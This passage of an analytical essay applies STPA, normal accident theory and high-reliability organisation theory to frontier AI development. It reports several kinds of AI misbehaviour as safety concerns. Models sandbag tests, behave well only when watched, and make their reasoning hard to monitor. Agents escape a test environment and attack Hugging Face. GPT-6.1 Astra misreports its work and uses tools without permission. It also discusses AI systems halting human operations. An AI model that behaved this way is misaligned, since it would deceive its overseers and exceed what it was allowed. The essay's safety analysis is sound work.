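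Feakins and colleagues also object that developers tend to argue at the end of development that a model is safe because testing has revealed no serious problem. Aircraft engineers test their designs too, but they base their main argument for safety on decisions they made throughout development. STPA suits this approach because engineers can begin it while a design is still easy to change. In the release example, they could build in the ability to withdraw the model, and do so before anyone depended on it.

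### The lack of probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so a team with 250 scenarios cannot tell from the analysis which fixes would reduce risk most. Touzet and colleagues would like regulators to compare risk with a numerical limit, but a list of scenarios without likelihoods does not allow this.

Mylius replies that numbers can also mislead when there is little data and the worst events have no precedent. For this reason, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* does not rank its scenarios and leaves the ranking to companies that have incident and monitoring records. Analysts can still set priorities by severity, since STPA links every scenario to the losses it could cause. This helps them put threats to life ahead of inconveniences, but it doesn't show which routes to disaster are more common.

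A company could also combine the two approaches by using STPA to find scenarios that its fault trees lack, then estimating probabilities for those where it has useful data. It would need to keep the other scenarios too, because a scenario without a reliable probability may still be likely.

### Differences between analysts

Two analysts could study the same company and draw different diagrams. One might treat the monitoring team as a controller, while the other might include it under "managers" and never consider its mistakes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* accepts that other analysts would probably find a different set of hazards, but argues that STPA makes each judgement visible, so a reviewer can challenge it.

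That defence works for judgements that are written down, but a reviewer may not notice what everyone left out. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon therefore suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives the last step a more formal structure, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to make gaps easier to spot. This structure would not reveal a controller missing from the diagram in step 2. Each of the AI trials relied on a single team for its main analysis, so the trials don't measure how far separate teams would agree.

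Language models could make it cheaper to repeat an analysis, as Mylius suggests, but they also bring new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines these hazards by applying STPA to the AI tools that help people carry out STPA. Such a tool might send out a report that still contains errors, or someone might alter the system description to steer the results. Since copies of one model may miss the same problems, a company should also compare their analyses with one by an independent human team.

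### When the process model is badly wrong

The most serious difficulty is giving the controller an accurate process model of the AI system. Engineers usually correct a wrong one by improving the feedback, for example by adding a second sensor, but this may not be enough for an opaque AI model.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways people could misunderstand the AI they are trying to control. They might think a model has learned the intended goal when it has learned a similar one that their tests cannot distinguish from it. They might underestimate its abilities, especially if it deliberately performs badly in tests, or overestimate them and rely on it for work it cannot do. A model might also behave well only when it expects people to be checking. More feedback of the same kind would then make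 people more confident without improving their understanding of the model.

Process models also go out of date quickly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* points out that an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight, while its monitors are still set up for the previous version. In the release example, managers might understand the model correctly when they approve it but be wrong about it a week later.

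Barrett and colleagues partly defend using STPA for AI, pointing out that safety engineers already use it for systems that contain people, who are also hard to understand and sometimes deceptive. They add that a chief executive can control an organisation whose combined abilities far exceed any individual's. But they acknowledge that an AI system might act much faster than people and deceive on a larger scale, and that controlling a superintelligent AI would be a different problem. Another difference is that copies of one model may all behave alike, whereas employees disagree with each other and may report misconduct.

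STPA allows for errors in process models, which analysts look for in step 4, but someone must be able to correct those errors or limit their effects. Barrett and colleagues argue that if nobody can, the analysis could still be valuable by showing designers that they should not build the system. It would do so only if the analysts recognised that control was missing. If they wrongly believed that the tests and monitors worked, their diagram would show a complete set of controls even though nobody controlled the model.

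Companies depend less on an accurate picture if they also apply least privilege, because it is much easier for engineers to check which systems a model can reach than to check its goals.

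## Normal accident theory and where frontier AI sits on Perrow's chart

STPA depends on analysts working out how the parts of a system could interact unsafely. Charles Perrow doubted that this is always possible. According to his normal accident theory, the parts of some systems interact in ways nobody can foresee, and failures spread faster than people can respond. He argued that such a system will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though they may be very rare.

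### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

The combined failures baffled the operators. A relief valve had stuck open, and pockets of steam caused readings that were correct but misleading, an effect the designers had not imagined. Following their training, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, which made things worse. The core kept heating, so they had little time to work out what their instruments meant. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours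 into the accident.

Others have put more of the blame on how people ran the industry. The President's Commission that investigated the accident criticised how both the nuclear companies and their regulator approached safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that the plant's operators had for years dealt with small faults through informal workarounds, without reporting or analysing them. The paper presents this as an addition to Perrow's explanation, but it also makes Three Mile Island a less clear example of his theory, because in the purest kind of normal accident nobody does anything seriously wrong. Perrow agreed that the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he argued that trying harder would not have been enough.

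### The two properties and the chart

Perrow's theory applies to systems with two properties, the first of which is interactive complexity. In an interactively complex system, one component may serve several others, later stages may feed back into earlier ones, and operators rely on indirect readings of a process they only partly understand. The parts of a linear system are separate, and an operator can see which one has failed.

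The other property is tight coupling, which means that steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Any spare capacity has to be part of the original design. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or improvise a substitute.

Perrow plotted familiar systems on a chart of these two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
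|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, continuous production of drugs or bread | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, single-goal agencies such as the post office | Universities, research and development firms, welfare agencies, military adventures |

Normal accidents occur in systems at the top right of Perrow's chart, which are both complex and tightly coupled. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault can spread by a route that nobody was watching. A dam failure is easy to understand but hard to stop. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision before much harm is done.

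Interactive complexity is different from size. Perrow thought that unexpected interactions were unlikely even in a system with many parts, if the parts were linked in a linear way. Hendrycks's textbook, however, defines complexity as a large number of interactions, and *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) mentions the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an early large language model. The paper makes a better case for AI's interactive complexity in its history of machine translation. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the output of each one. A single neural network now does the whole job, without those checkpoints.

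Systems can also move on the chart. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when rules on separation and narrow routes put more space between aircraft.

### Central or local control

Perrow thought systems in the top right of his chart posed a dilemma for managers. Tight coupling requires central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system and order a fast response, but complexity requires local control, because only the people close to the work can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without a massive and inefficient redesign. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations disagree, and argue that organisations with a strong shared culture can combine central goals with local decisions.

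Williams and Yampolskiy recommend that developers reduce the complexity around the AI component and add centralised control when the risk of a system accident is medium or higher. Central control would help a company stop a fast-moving failure. But if only an engineer reading one agent's log can see that something is wrong, sending every decision to headquarters will delay the response. A company could reduce this delay by letting anyone close to the work pause a system, but letting only people who can see the whole system decide when to restart it. This works only if pausing is safe, which it may not be for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records.

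### Safeguards that add complexity

Engineers usually respond to the risk of failure by adding alarms, backups and automatic shutdowns. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that these precautions make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, added for extra safety, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

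Hendrycks includes this objection in his textbook, noting that operators may receive contradictory instructions from several monitors and not know which to believe. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) extends it to automatic fail-safes and tripwires, which can fail unnoticed or react in unexpected ways.

AI agents that manage other computer systems may cause a similar problem. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) explains that a controller has to be complex to handle many different situations. That complexity does little harm while the system is healthy, but when the system enters a state the agents can't handle, the engineers who take over have to understand both the original fault and whatever the agents did about it.

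Perrow's argument applies less well to safeguards that make a system simpler. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept his argument about redundancy but object that he considers no other engineering solution. Designers can also replace a hazardous material, separate parts that do not need to be connected, or shape plugs to fit only the right socket. In AI, a second monitor adds a component that may disagree with the first, whereas removing an agent's access to a payment system eliminates a whole set of possible interactions. Developers should therefore look for connections to remove before adding another layer of checking.

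### Six frontier AI cases

Hendrycks states the two properties but does not put AI on the chart. No single point would be right, because the same model can be part of very different systems. The placements below apply Perrow's criteria to six cases:

| Case | Interactions | Coupling | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Complex | Loose, if the model cannot affect the outside world | Saved checkpoints, automatic halts |
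| A chatbot with a human reader | Complex inside the model, fairly linear outside it | Loose | More time and better evidence for checking answers |
| An agent acting through tools | Complex | Loose or tight, depending on what it can change | Human approval, rollback |
| A large team of agents | Complex | Tight if they share resources | Rate limits, separate workspaces |
| Many businesses relying on one model | Linear in an outage, complex after a change in behaviour | Tight where there is no fallback | Staged updates, a second supplier |
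| The company as an organisation | Complex | Loose in research, tighter near a release | Flexible release dates, authority to stop |

#### A training run

Engineers monitor a training run through indirect measurements, such as the model's average error, and can infer little from them about what the model is learning. Developers may also use one model's output as the reward for training another, so errors can feed back into training. These features make training complex, but it is usually loosely coupled because engineers can pause a run, examine the model and return to a saved checkpoint.

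The developers who accidentally trained GPT-2 to write offensive text had this slack but could not use it while they were asleep. Coupling is much tighter if a model can act on live systems during training, because restoring a checkpoint recovers the model but not any files it deleted elsewhere.

#### A chatbot with a human reader

A chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. The reader can wait, consult another source or ignore the answer, so the system is loosely coupled even though the model is opaque. Maas makes a similar exception for software that advises on criminal sentences, because officials act slowly enough that they might spot errors. Loose coupling makes harm easier to catch but doesn't ensure that anyone looks for it, and Maas still regards biased sentencing advice as a serious problem.

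If a reader copies every answer straight into another program, the delay disappears and the coupling tightens. A company could restore some of the delay by showing its sources and asking for a second opinion on important decisions.

#### An agent acting through tools

An agent's actions change its surroundings, and the results affect what it does next. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) lists this feedback as a source of failure, along with the agent's changing internal state and the software that coordinates its work. The interactions are therefore complex, but how tightly the system is coupled depends on the agent's tools. A programmer can discard edits an agent makes to a separate copy of some code, but nobody may be able to reverse a payment or recover the only copy of a deleted file in time.

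Rollback makes mistakes easier to reverse, and human approval adds a delay before an action is carried out. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen for a language model connected to a car's controls. This would suit a change of destination better than emergency braking, which can't wait for the driver to answer. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added more reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a failure that lost the company orders. Since users of Claude Code approved about 93% of requests, companies should save such reviews for actions that are hard to reverse.

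#### A large team of agents

Teams of agents come closest to the top right of the chart. They exchange messages, share files and compete for computing power, often faster than a person can follow. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and similar, and that keep trusting one another when some of them act harmfully. Perrow's tight coupling is different, because it means having little slack or time, but both kinds of coupling help errors spread.

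In Anthropic's experiment with shared computing jobs, one run produced 2.4 million requests. A limit on each agent's requests would have loosened the coupling, even if no one had predicted why the agents would send so many. The team of agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem was more loosely coupled because they worked on separate branches.

Unexpected interactions between agents do not yet account for most publicly documented failures of AI agents. *The CASE Framework* (2026) classified 62 such failures up to July 2026 and traced only seven, or 11%, mainly to the layer that includes coordination between agents, which was fewer than expected. The result fits Perrow's view that failures of single components are far more common than system accidents. But the count may be too low, because the paper assigned each failure only one main cause, and investigators may blame a single component for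 an interaction that nobody understood.

#### Many businesses relying on one model

When many businesses use the same model, it becomes what Perrow calls a common-mode connection. If the model goes offline, the failure is like a dam failure, with a clear cause and immediate effects for everyone who depends on it. An update that subtly changes the model's behaviour is more complex. It might make one customer's software reject valid orders and another's approve bad ones, and neither customer would have reason to suspect the update.

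A provider can limit the damage by updating a few customers first and letting the rest stay on the old version for a while. Customers can keep a manual process or a second supplier. Maas likewise recommends variety among AI systems, although a rival model may share some errors.

The world may also have more slack than this suggests. Many computer systems failed at the start of 2000 because of the way they stored dates, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credited extensive repairs beforehand, and also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He considered his theory best suited to single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely connected to one another. A business that can work on paper for a day is in much less danger than one with no alternative to the model.

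#### The company as an organisation

Perrow placed research and development firms among the complex but loosely coupled systems, and much of a frontier AI company fits that description. Researchers can abandon an experiment, try a different method or repeat a test next month. But the company also runs a service for customers and may be racing a rival to release its next model, and a fixed release date takes away much of the researchers' slack.

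Perrow points out that production pressure also increases the number of small failures that could combine. A company can reduce both effects by letting release dates move and giving someone outside the product team the authority to stop a release. If agents take over more of its research and pass results directly to one another, the company may move from the university's part of the chart towards the chemical plant's.

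### Earlier placements of AI

In 2018, Maas placed AI near the top right of Perrow's chart. He argued that many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because they are opaque and act very quickly. His examples included automated trading and automated weapons, where rival systems could react to each other and start a "flash war" before anyone intervened.

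In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues plotted current AI as complex but not tightly coupled, since few systems passed one model's output directly to another. They expected future models to be both. They differ from Maas mostly because they were thinking mainly of language technology. According to *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, OpenAI has since begun connecting its chat models to other services through plug-ins.

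Williams and Yampolskiy gave separate ratings to the different things that each AI system controlled:

| System | What it controls | Coupling | Complexity | Risk of a system accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | Its movement | Medium | Moderate | Medium |
| Roomba | Cleanliness of the floor | Loose | Linear | Low |
| HAL 9000, the fictional spaceship computer | Life support | High | Moderate | High |
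| HAL 9000 | Navigation | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot | Its posts | High | High | Catastrophic |

Their approach explains why one model can belong in several places on the chart. HAL's navigation was loosely coupled because the crew planned manoeuvres well in advance, while a fault in life support could spread at once. But "catastrophic" is a confusing label for Tay, because they rated its potential damage to other people as low. The chart covers how easily failures combine and spread, so an analyst has to assess the possible harm separately.

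Recent writers have applied the theory more loosely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses it to divide risks into those with linear and non-linear causes, and recommends STPA for the non-linear ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term to an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, but does not assess the system's complexity or coupling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a better standard, arguing that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI deployment must explain the relevant interactions. Without that explanation, "normal accident" may mean only that a complicated system failed.

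### Problems with the theory

There is no agreed way to measure either property. Williams and Yampolskiy used only coarse categories because they thought finer ones would be arbitrary. They also accept that a process can seem complex to a beginner and linear to an experienced operator. The two properties may not be independent, since Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the concepts are poorly defined and that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. However, Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that found a way to measure both properties in the petroleum industry and supported his theory.

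The word "inevitable" also leaves out the rate. Suppose that accidents strike a system at random, at an average rate of *r* per year. The chance of at least one accident in *T* years is

1 − e^(−*rT*)

For any rate above zero, the chance of at least one accident approaches certainty as the years pass. If the average is one accident every 10 years, the chance of an accident within a decade is 63%. If it is one every 10,000 years, the chance is 0.1%. Both accidents are inevitable in the long run, but a regulator would treat the two systems very differently. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a similar objection from Shrivastava and colleagues, that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes".

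The theory seems hard to disprove, because a plant that has run safely for 50 years could still have a normal accident tomorrow. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* adds that whether an event counts as a normal accident can depend on where an analyst draws the system's boundary. If a faulty update to a model disrupts a hospital, the provider may see one defective component, while the hospital may see an unforeseen interaction between the update, its booking software and its staff.

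Perrow applied the label "system accident" sparingly. He wrote that Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl did not truly qualify, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. AI writers have often missed this distinction. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had described. The section on organisational risks in the 2023 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues opens with Challenger, then adopts Perrow's view that accidents are normal. A company that blames complexity for an avoidable accident may leave the bad decisions behind it uncorrected.

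### Abandon, scale back or redesign

If a system in the top right of his chart could cause a catastrophe, Perrow wanted society to abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and loosely coupled. Hendrycks's summary of the theory keeps the advice to reduce complexity but omits the option of abandoning a system. Bianchi and colleagues reject that option for AI as a whole because they consider it too closely tied to future economic development.

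The Foundation for American Innovation argues a society may reasonably decide that a normal accident costs less than rebuilding a technology. It even welcomes relatively inexpensive incidents because people can learn from them. This argument is reasonable for failures that people can contain and study, but it does not address Perrow's concern about systems whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

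Dulac and colleagues consider Perrow too pessimistic about redesign, since a simpler and less tightly coupled system can usually achieve the same basic goals. People can also decide whether to allow each use of AI separately. An electricity company could let an agent draft maintenance plans for engineers to review, but not let it switch parts of the grid on and off.

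## High-reliability organisations and whether AI companies can become them

Perrow's theory predicts serious accidents wherever people run a complex, tightly coupled technology, yet some organisations run such technologies for years with very few serious accidents. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn how. They and their colleagues observed US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which they called high-reliability organisations (HROs).

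*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* quotes a definition that requires a high-reliability organisation to operate at high capacity as well as low risk. An aircraft carrier that avoided flight accidents by never launching aircraft would not qualify, and neither would an AI company that stayed safe by releasing nothing.

On an aircraft carrier, orders normally follow rank, but during flight operations decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. In one case, a seaman on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent all the airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the seaman at a formal ceremony.

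### The five principles as practices

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed research on high-reliability organisations into five principles, which Weick and Sutcliffe later popularised among managers. Dietterich applied the principles to AI in 2018, and Hendrycks's textbook includes them too.

*Preoccupation with failure* means that staff report every mistake and near miss, and treat a long period without reports as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. If a firewall stopped an AI agent from reaching a forbidden server, the company would investigate as thoroughly as if the agent had reached it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI expanded on this limitation six days after releasing the model. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could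 help by spotting anomalies, but thinks they are worse at spotting near misses.

*Reluctance to simplify* means looking for several explanations of an event. HROs hire people with varied training, rotate them between jobs and hold adversarial reviews. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the simple explanation is that the model made a mistake, but the instructions may also have been ambiguous, the permissions may have been too broad, or training may have rewarded finishing quickly too much. An AI company applying this principle would ask people from different teams to argue for each explanation.

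*Sensitivity to operations* requires a small group that always has a detailed picture of the system and keeps checking whether known inputs explain its behaviour. At an AI company, this group would watch training runs and working agents, including overnight. One of its main tools would be the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found this reasoning substantially harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model had more control over what it wrote, and in adversarial tests it sometimes avoided detection by deliberately underperforming.

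*Commitment to resilience* means practising for surprises. Teams rehearse improvised responses and learn to form new groups quickly. An AI company could hold unannounced drills in which staff had to withdraw a model within an hour, or run the company's servers without the AI agents that normally help. Hendrycks suggests using AI to come up with surprise scenarios.

*Under-specification of structures*, also called deference to expertise, lets people act on what they know regardless of rank. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and reports of anomalies circulate widely in the hope that the right expert will see them. At an AI company, this would let a junior evaluator pause a release. Wide circulation is harder to arrange because it conflicts with the principle of least privilege, under which AI companies limit who can see details of unreleased models to prevent theft and leaks. A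 company could circulate a description of the odd behaviour while restricting the model's technical details.

### Safety culture

All five practices depend on safety culture, which is how seriously people in an organisation take safety and how this affects what they do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes a strong safety culture as one whose members treat safety as a key objective rather than a constraint on their work. In such a culture, leaders show commitment to safety, individuals take responsibility for it, and people can discuss risks without fear of retribution.

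The survey also distinguishes a questioning attitude from a security mindset. A questioning attitude means looking for discrepancies in current work, such as a test that passed suspiciously easily, while a security mindset means asking how an attacker could make the system fail. An AI company needs both, since some of its hazards are accidental and others come from adversaries that can search for weaknesses.

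People can defeat a good technical safeguard if the culture around it is poor. The survey cites Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, who said that until 1977 the US Air Force kept the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles set to eight zeros. Codes that simple would have given very little protection, but the Air Force has denied Blair's account.

Fear of blame can also silence people who know about a problem. In his chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe repeats Leveson's lesson that blame is the enemy of safety, and recommends a "just culture", which balances learning from mistakes with accountability. He notes that Boeing made unsafe design choices even though aviation is known for its safety culture. An industry's good reputation is therefore weak evidence that any one company in it is safe.

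Managers cannot install a culture the way they can install a monitor. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, argues that culture determines which safety actions people see as available and legitimate, but that people still have to take those actions. For example, a company may give every employee the power to pause a release. If the first person to use that power loses a promotion, few others will use it, even though they still formally have it.

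### Teams of people and AI systems

Following Dietterich, Hendrycks also uses HRO theory as a design goal for teams of people and AI systems. On this view, the AI systems should follow the five principles too. They would monitor their own behaviour and that of the people they work with for anomalies and near misses. They would also detect the limits of their own expertise and send each problem to a person who could handle it.

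Dietterich cites the US Navy as a precedent. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the automated Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The Navy later adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers.

The same software may be safe in one team and dangerous in another. In 15 deployments of face recognition at public events, police in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, about 91% of the total. Dietterich thinks officers at such events could cope by checking every alarm carefully. A single officer with a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, would have no time to check.

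Dietterich proposes that AI systems monitor the human organisation for problems such as complacency and hubris, and have the power to halt operations when they find them. This could help a tired team, but it would also give an AI system authority over the people who are supposed to oversee it. Hubris is hard to define, and a halt can be dangerous. A safer version would let the system raise an alarm and have someone outside the team decide whether to halt.

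The design goal also assumes that AI systems will report their own mistakes, as the seaman did. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, described below, showed that this can't be taken for granted.

### The dispute with Perrow and Sagan's near misses

HRO researchers cited the organisations they studied as evidence that good management can prevent accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this claim in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. The weapons looked like a favourable case for HRO theory because the military had discipline, ample money and many backups, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan found a long series of near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than HRO theory did.

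On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. The guard fired at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

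Sagan also showed how a backup could create danger. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. Its mission was to watch the early-warning radar there, so that commanders would know whether losing contact with the radar meant an attack. If the bomber had hit the radar station, commanders could have lost contact with both at once, much as they would have in a real attack.

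Both sides can cite such events as evidence. A follower of Perrow will point out that unrelated faults combined in ways nobody had planned for, and that luck prevented something worse. An HRO researcher will reply that the officer at Volk Field improvised a solution in time, which is what commitment to resilience means. La Porte also objected in a 1994 reply, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, that the Berkeley group had never claimed good management could prevent every accident.

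The record does not settle the dispute. Suppose an organisation has had 20 independent near misses and no accident. If each near miss had a one in ten chance of becoming an accident, the probability of no accidents would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If strong safeguards cut that chance to one in a thousand, the probability would be 98%. An accident-free record is therefore about eight times as likely with strong safeguards, but luck remains a realistic explanation. With only five near misses, such a record would be less than twice as likely with strong safeguards.

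Investigators can learn more from how each near miss ended than from a count of near misses. A near miss supports the HRO view if a planned safeguard worked and others were in place behind it, and Perrow's view if one person happened to notice the problem in time. AI companies would need to record these details and reward honest reports. Sagan found that military units had reasons to hide or play down embarrassing events, so their superiors often failed to learn from them.

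### Four doubts, checked against AI companies

Hendrycks gives four reasons why HRO theory may not apply widely. All four matter for AI companies, some more than others.

#### Knowledge of the technology

Air traffic controllers and reactor operators understand their technical processes almost completely, and those processes have changed little in decades. AI developers have neither advantage. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, David Krueger of the University of Montreal said, "We don't understand how AI works well enough to build it safely" (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*). Krueger campaigns for a pause in AI development, but OpenAI's own trouble monitoring GPT-6 Astra supports his point. OpenAI had also planned to release the next version only about a month later, which leaves staff little time to build the operating experience that HROs rely on.

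Williams and Yampolskiy list a "limited degree of trial-and-error learning" as a trait of high-reliability organisations. AI companies use trial and error much more freely, so they need good reports of what goes wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. However, most near misses would not count, because most of the incidents the Act defines involve actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially raises catastrophic risk.

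The public may also learn of incidents late. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), a forum post quoting the BBC, mentions incidents involving OpenAI's models that happened in June 2026 but became public only in late September. OpenAI may have studied them internally much sooner, but other developers had no public account to learn from until then.

#### Safety as part of the mission

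An airline that crashed often would soon lose its passengers, so it has a commercial reason to operate safely. AI companies sell capable models and compete to release them first. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025), a policy that a nuclear plant operator would find hard to defend.

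The two goals do overlap for failures that customers notice, since few businesses want an agent that lies about its work. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and avoiding "laziness" when the task gets difficult, so even here the safest model may not sell best. Customers have even less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

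Outside audits can partly make up for weak incentives. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices align with this code and with California's law. Anthropic planned its review with METR after break-ins by its models, whereas inspectors visit nuclear plants even when nothing has gone wrong.

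#### Loose coupling

Some HROs may owe their safety record partly to slack. Air traffic controllers, for instance, leave extra time between landings on the same runway. This weakens HRO theory as an answer to Perrow, because slack loosens coupling and he expected normal accidents only where coupling is tight. The role of slack is more encouraging for AI companies, because they can create slack before a release.

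In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, so it expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI also paused its largest reinforcement learning run and gave no date for resuming it, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported.

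#### Experts without the whole picture

Deference to expertise works only if the local expert knows enough. An evaluator who sees a worrying result may not know that security engineers have already blocked the behaviour, and those engineers may not know that it also appeared in training. A company can respond to this problem, as to Perrow's dilemma over central and local control, by letting local experts pause a release but not approve one.

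Employees also need protection when managers ignore their warnings. California's law forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Anyone on a carrier's deck can raise the alarm, but a product engineer at an AI company who noticed the same danger as a safety researcher might have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

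### Two OpenAI decisions in September 2026

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less honest with users than its predecessors about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at asking permission before continuing, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

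This looks like the behaviour of an HRO. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and the company acted on them before any customer was harmed, even though this meant giving up a more capable product just before its annual developer conference. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

The decision doesn't show who had the authority to stop the release. If executives agreed with the researchers, it doesn't show that the researchers could have stopped the release against the executives' wishes. Jain also said OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe, but spoke of an "extremely high bar" only for models it ships to users. The distinction matters because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July during internal testing.

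The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September suggests the opposite. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to reconsider, and as of 29 September he was still waiting for answers to his questions.

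Within one month, OpenAI rejected a model that had become less honest and released one that had become harder to monitor. An organisation with strong sensitivity to operations would take both changes seriously, because people who cannot follow a model's reasoning may also miss its dishonesty. OpenAI had, however, slowed GPT-6 Astra's release and significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. It largely judged for itself whether these measures made up for the weaker monitoring. Kate Devlin of King's College London similarly observed of GPT-6.1 Astra that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe.

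### Adopting single practices

AI companies fall well short of the conditions in which the Berkeley researchers found high reliability, especially in how well they understand their technology. Defenders of the theory can reply that a company may adopt individual practices without meeting all the conditions. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites research showing that organisations can sometimes stay safe despite unreliable components if they manage the components' known limits. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) turns preoccupation with failure into a rule that researchers should seek evidence that a danger is absent and invite public audits, criticism and red teaming.

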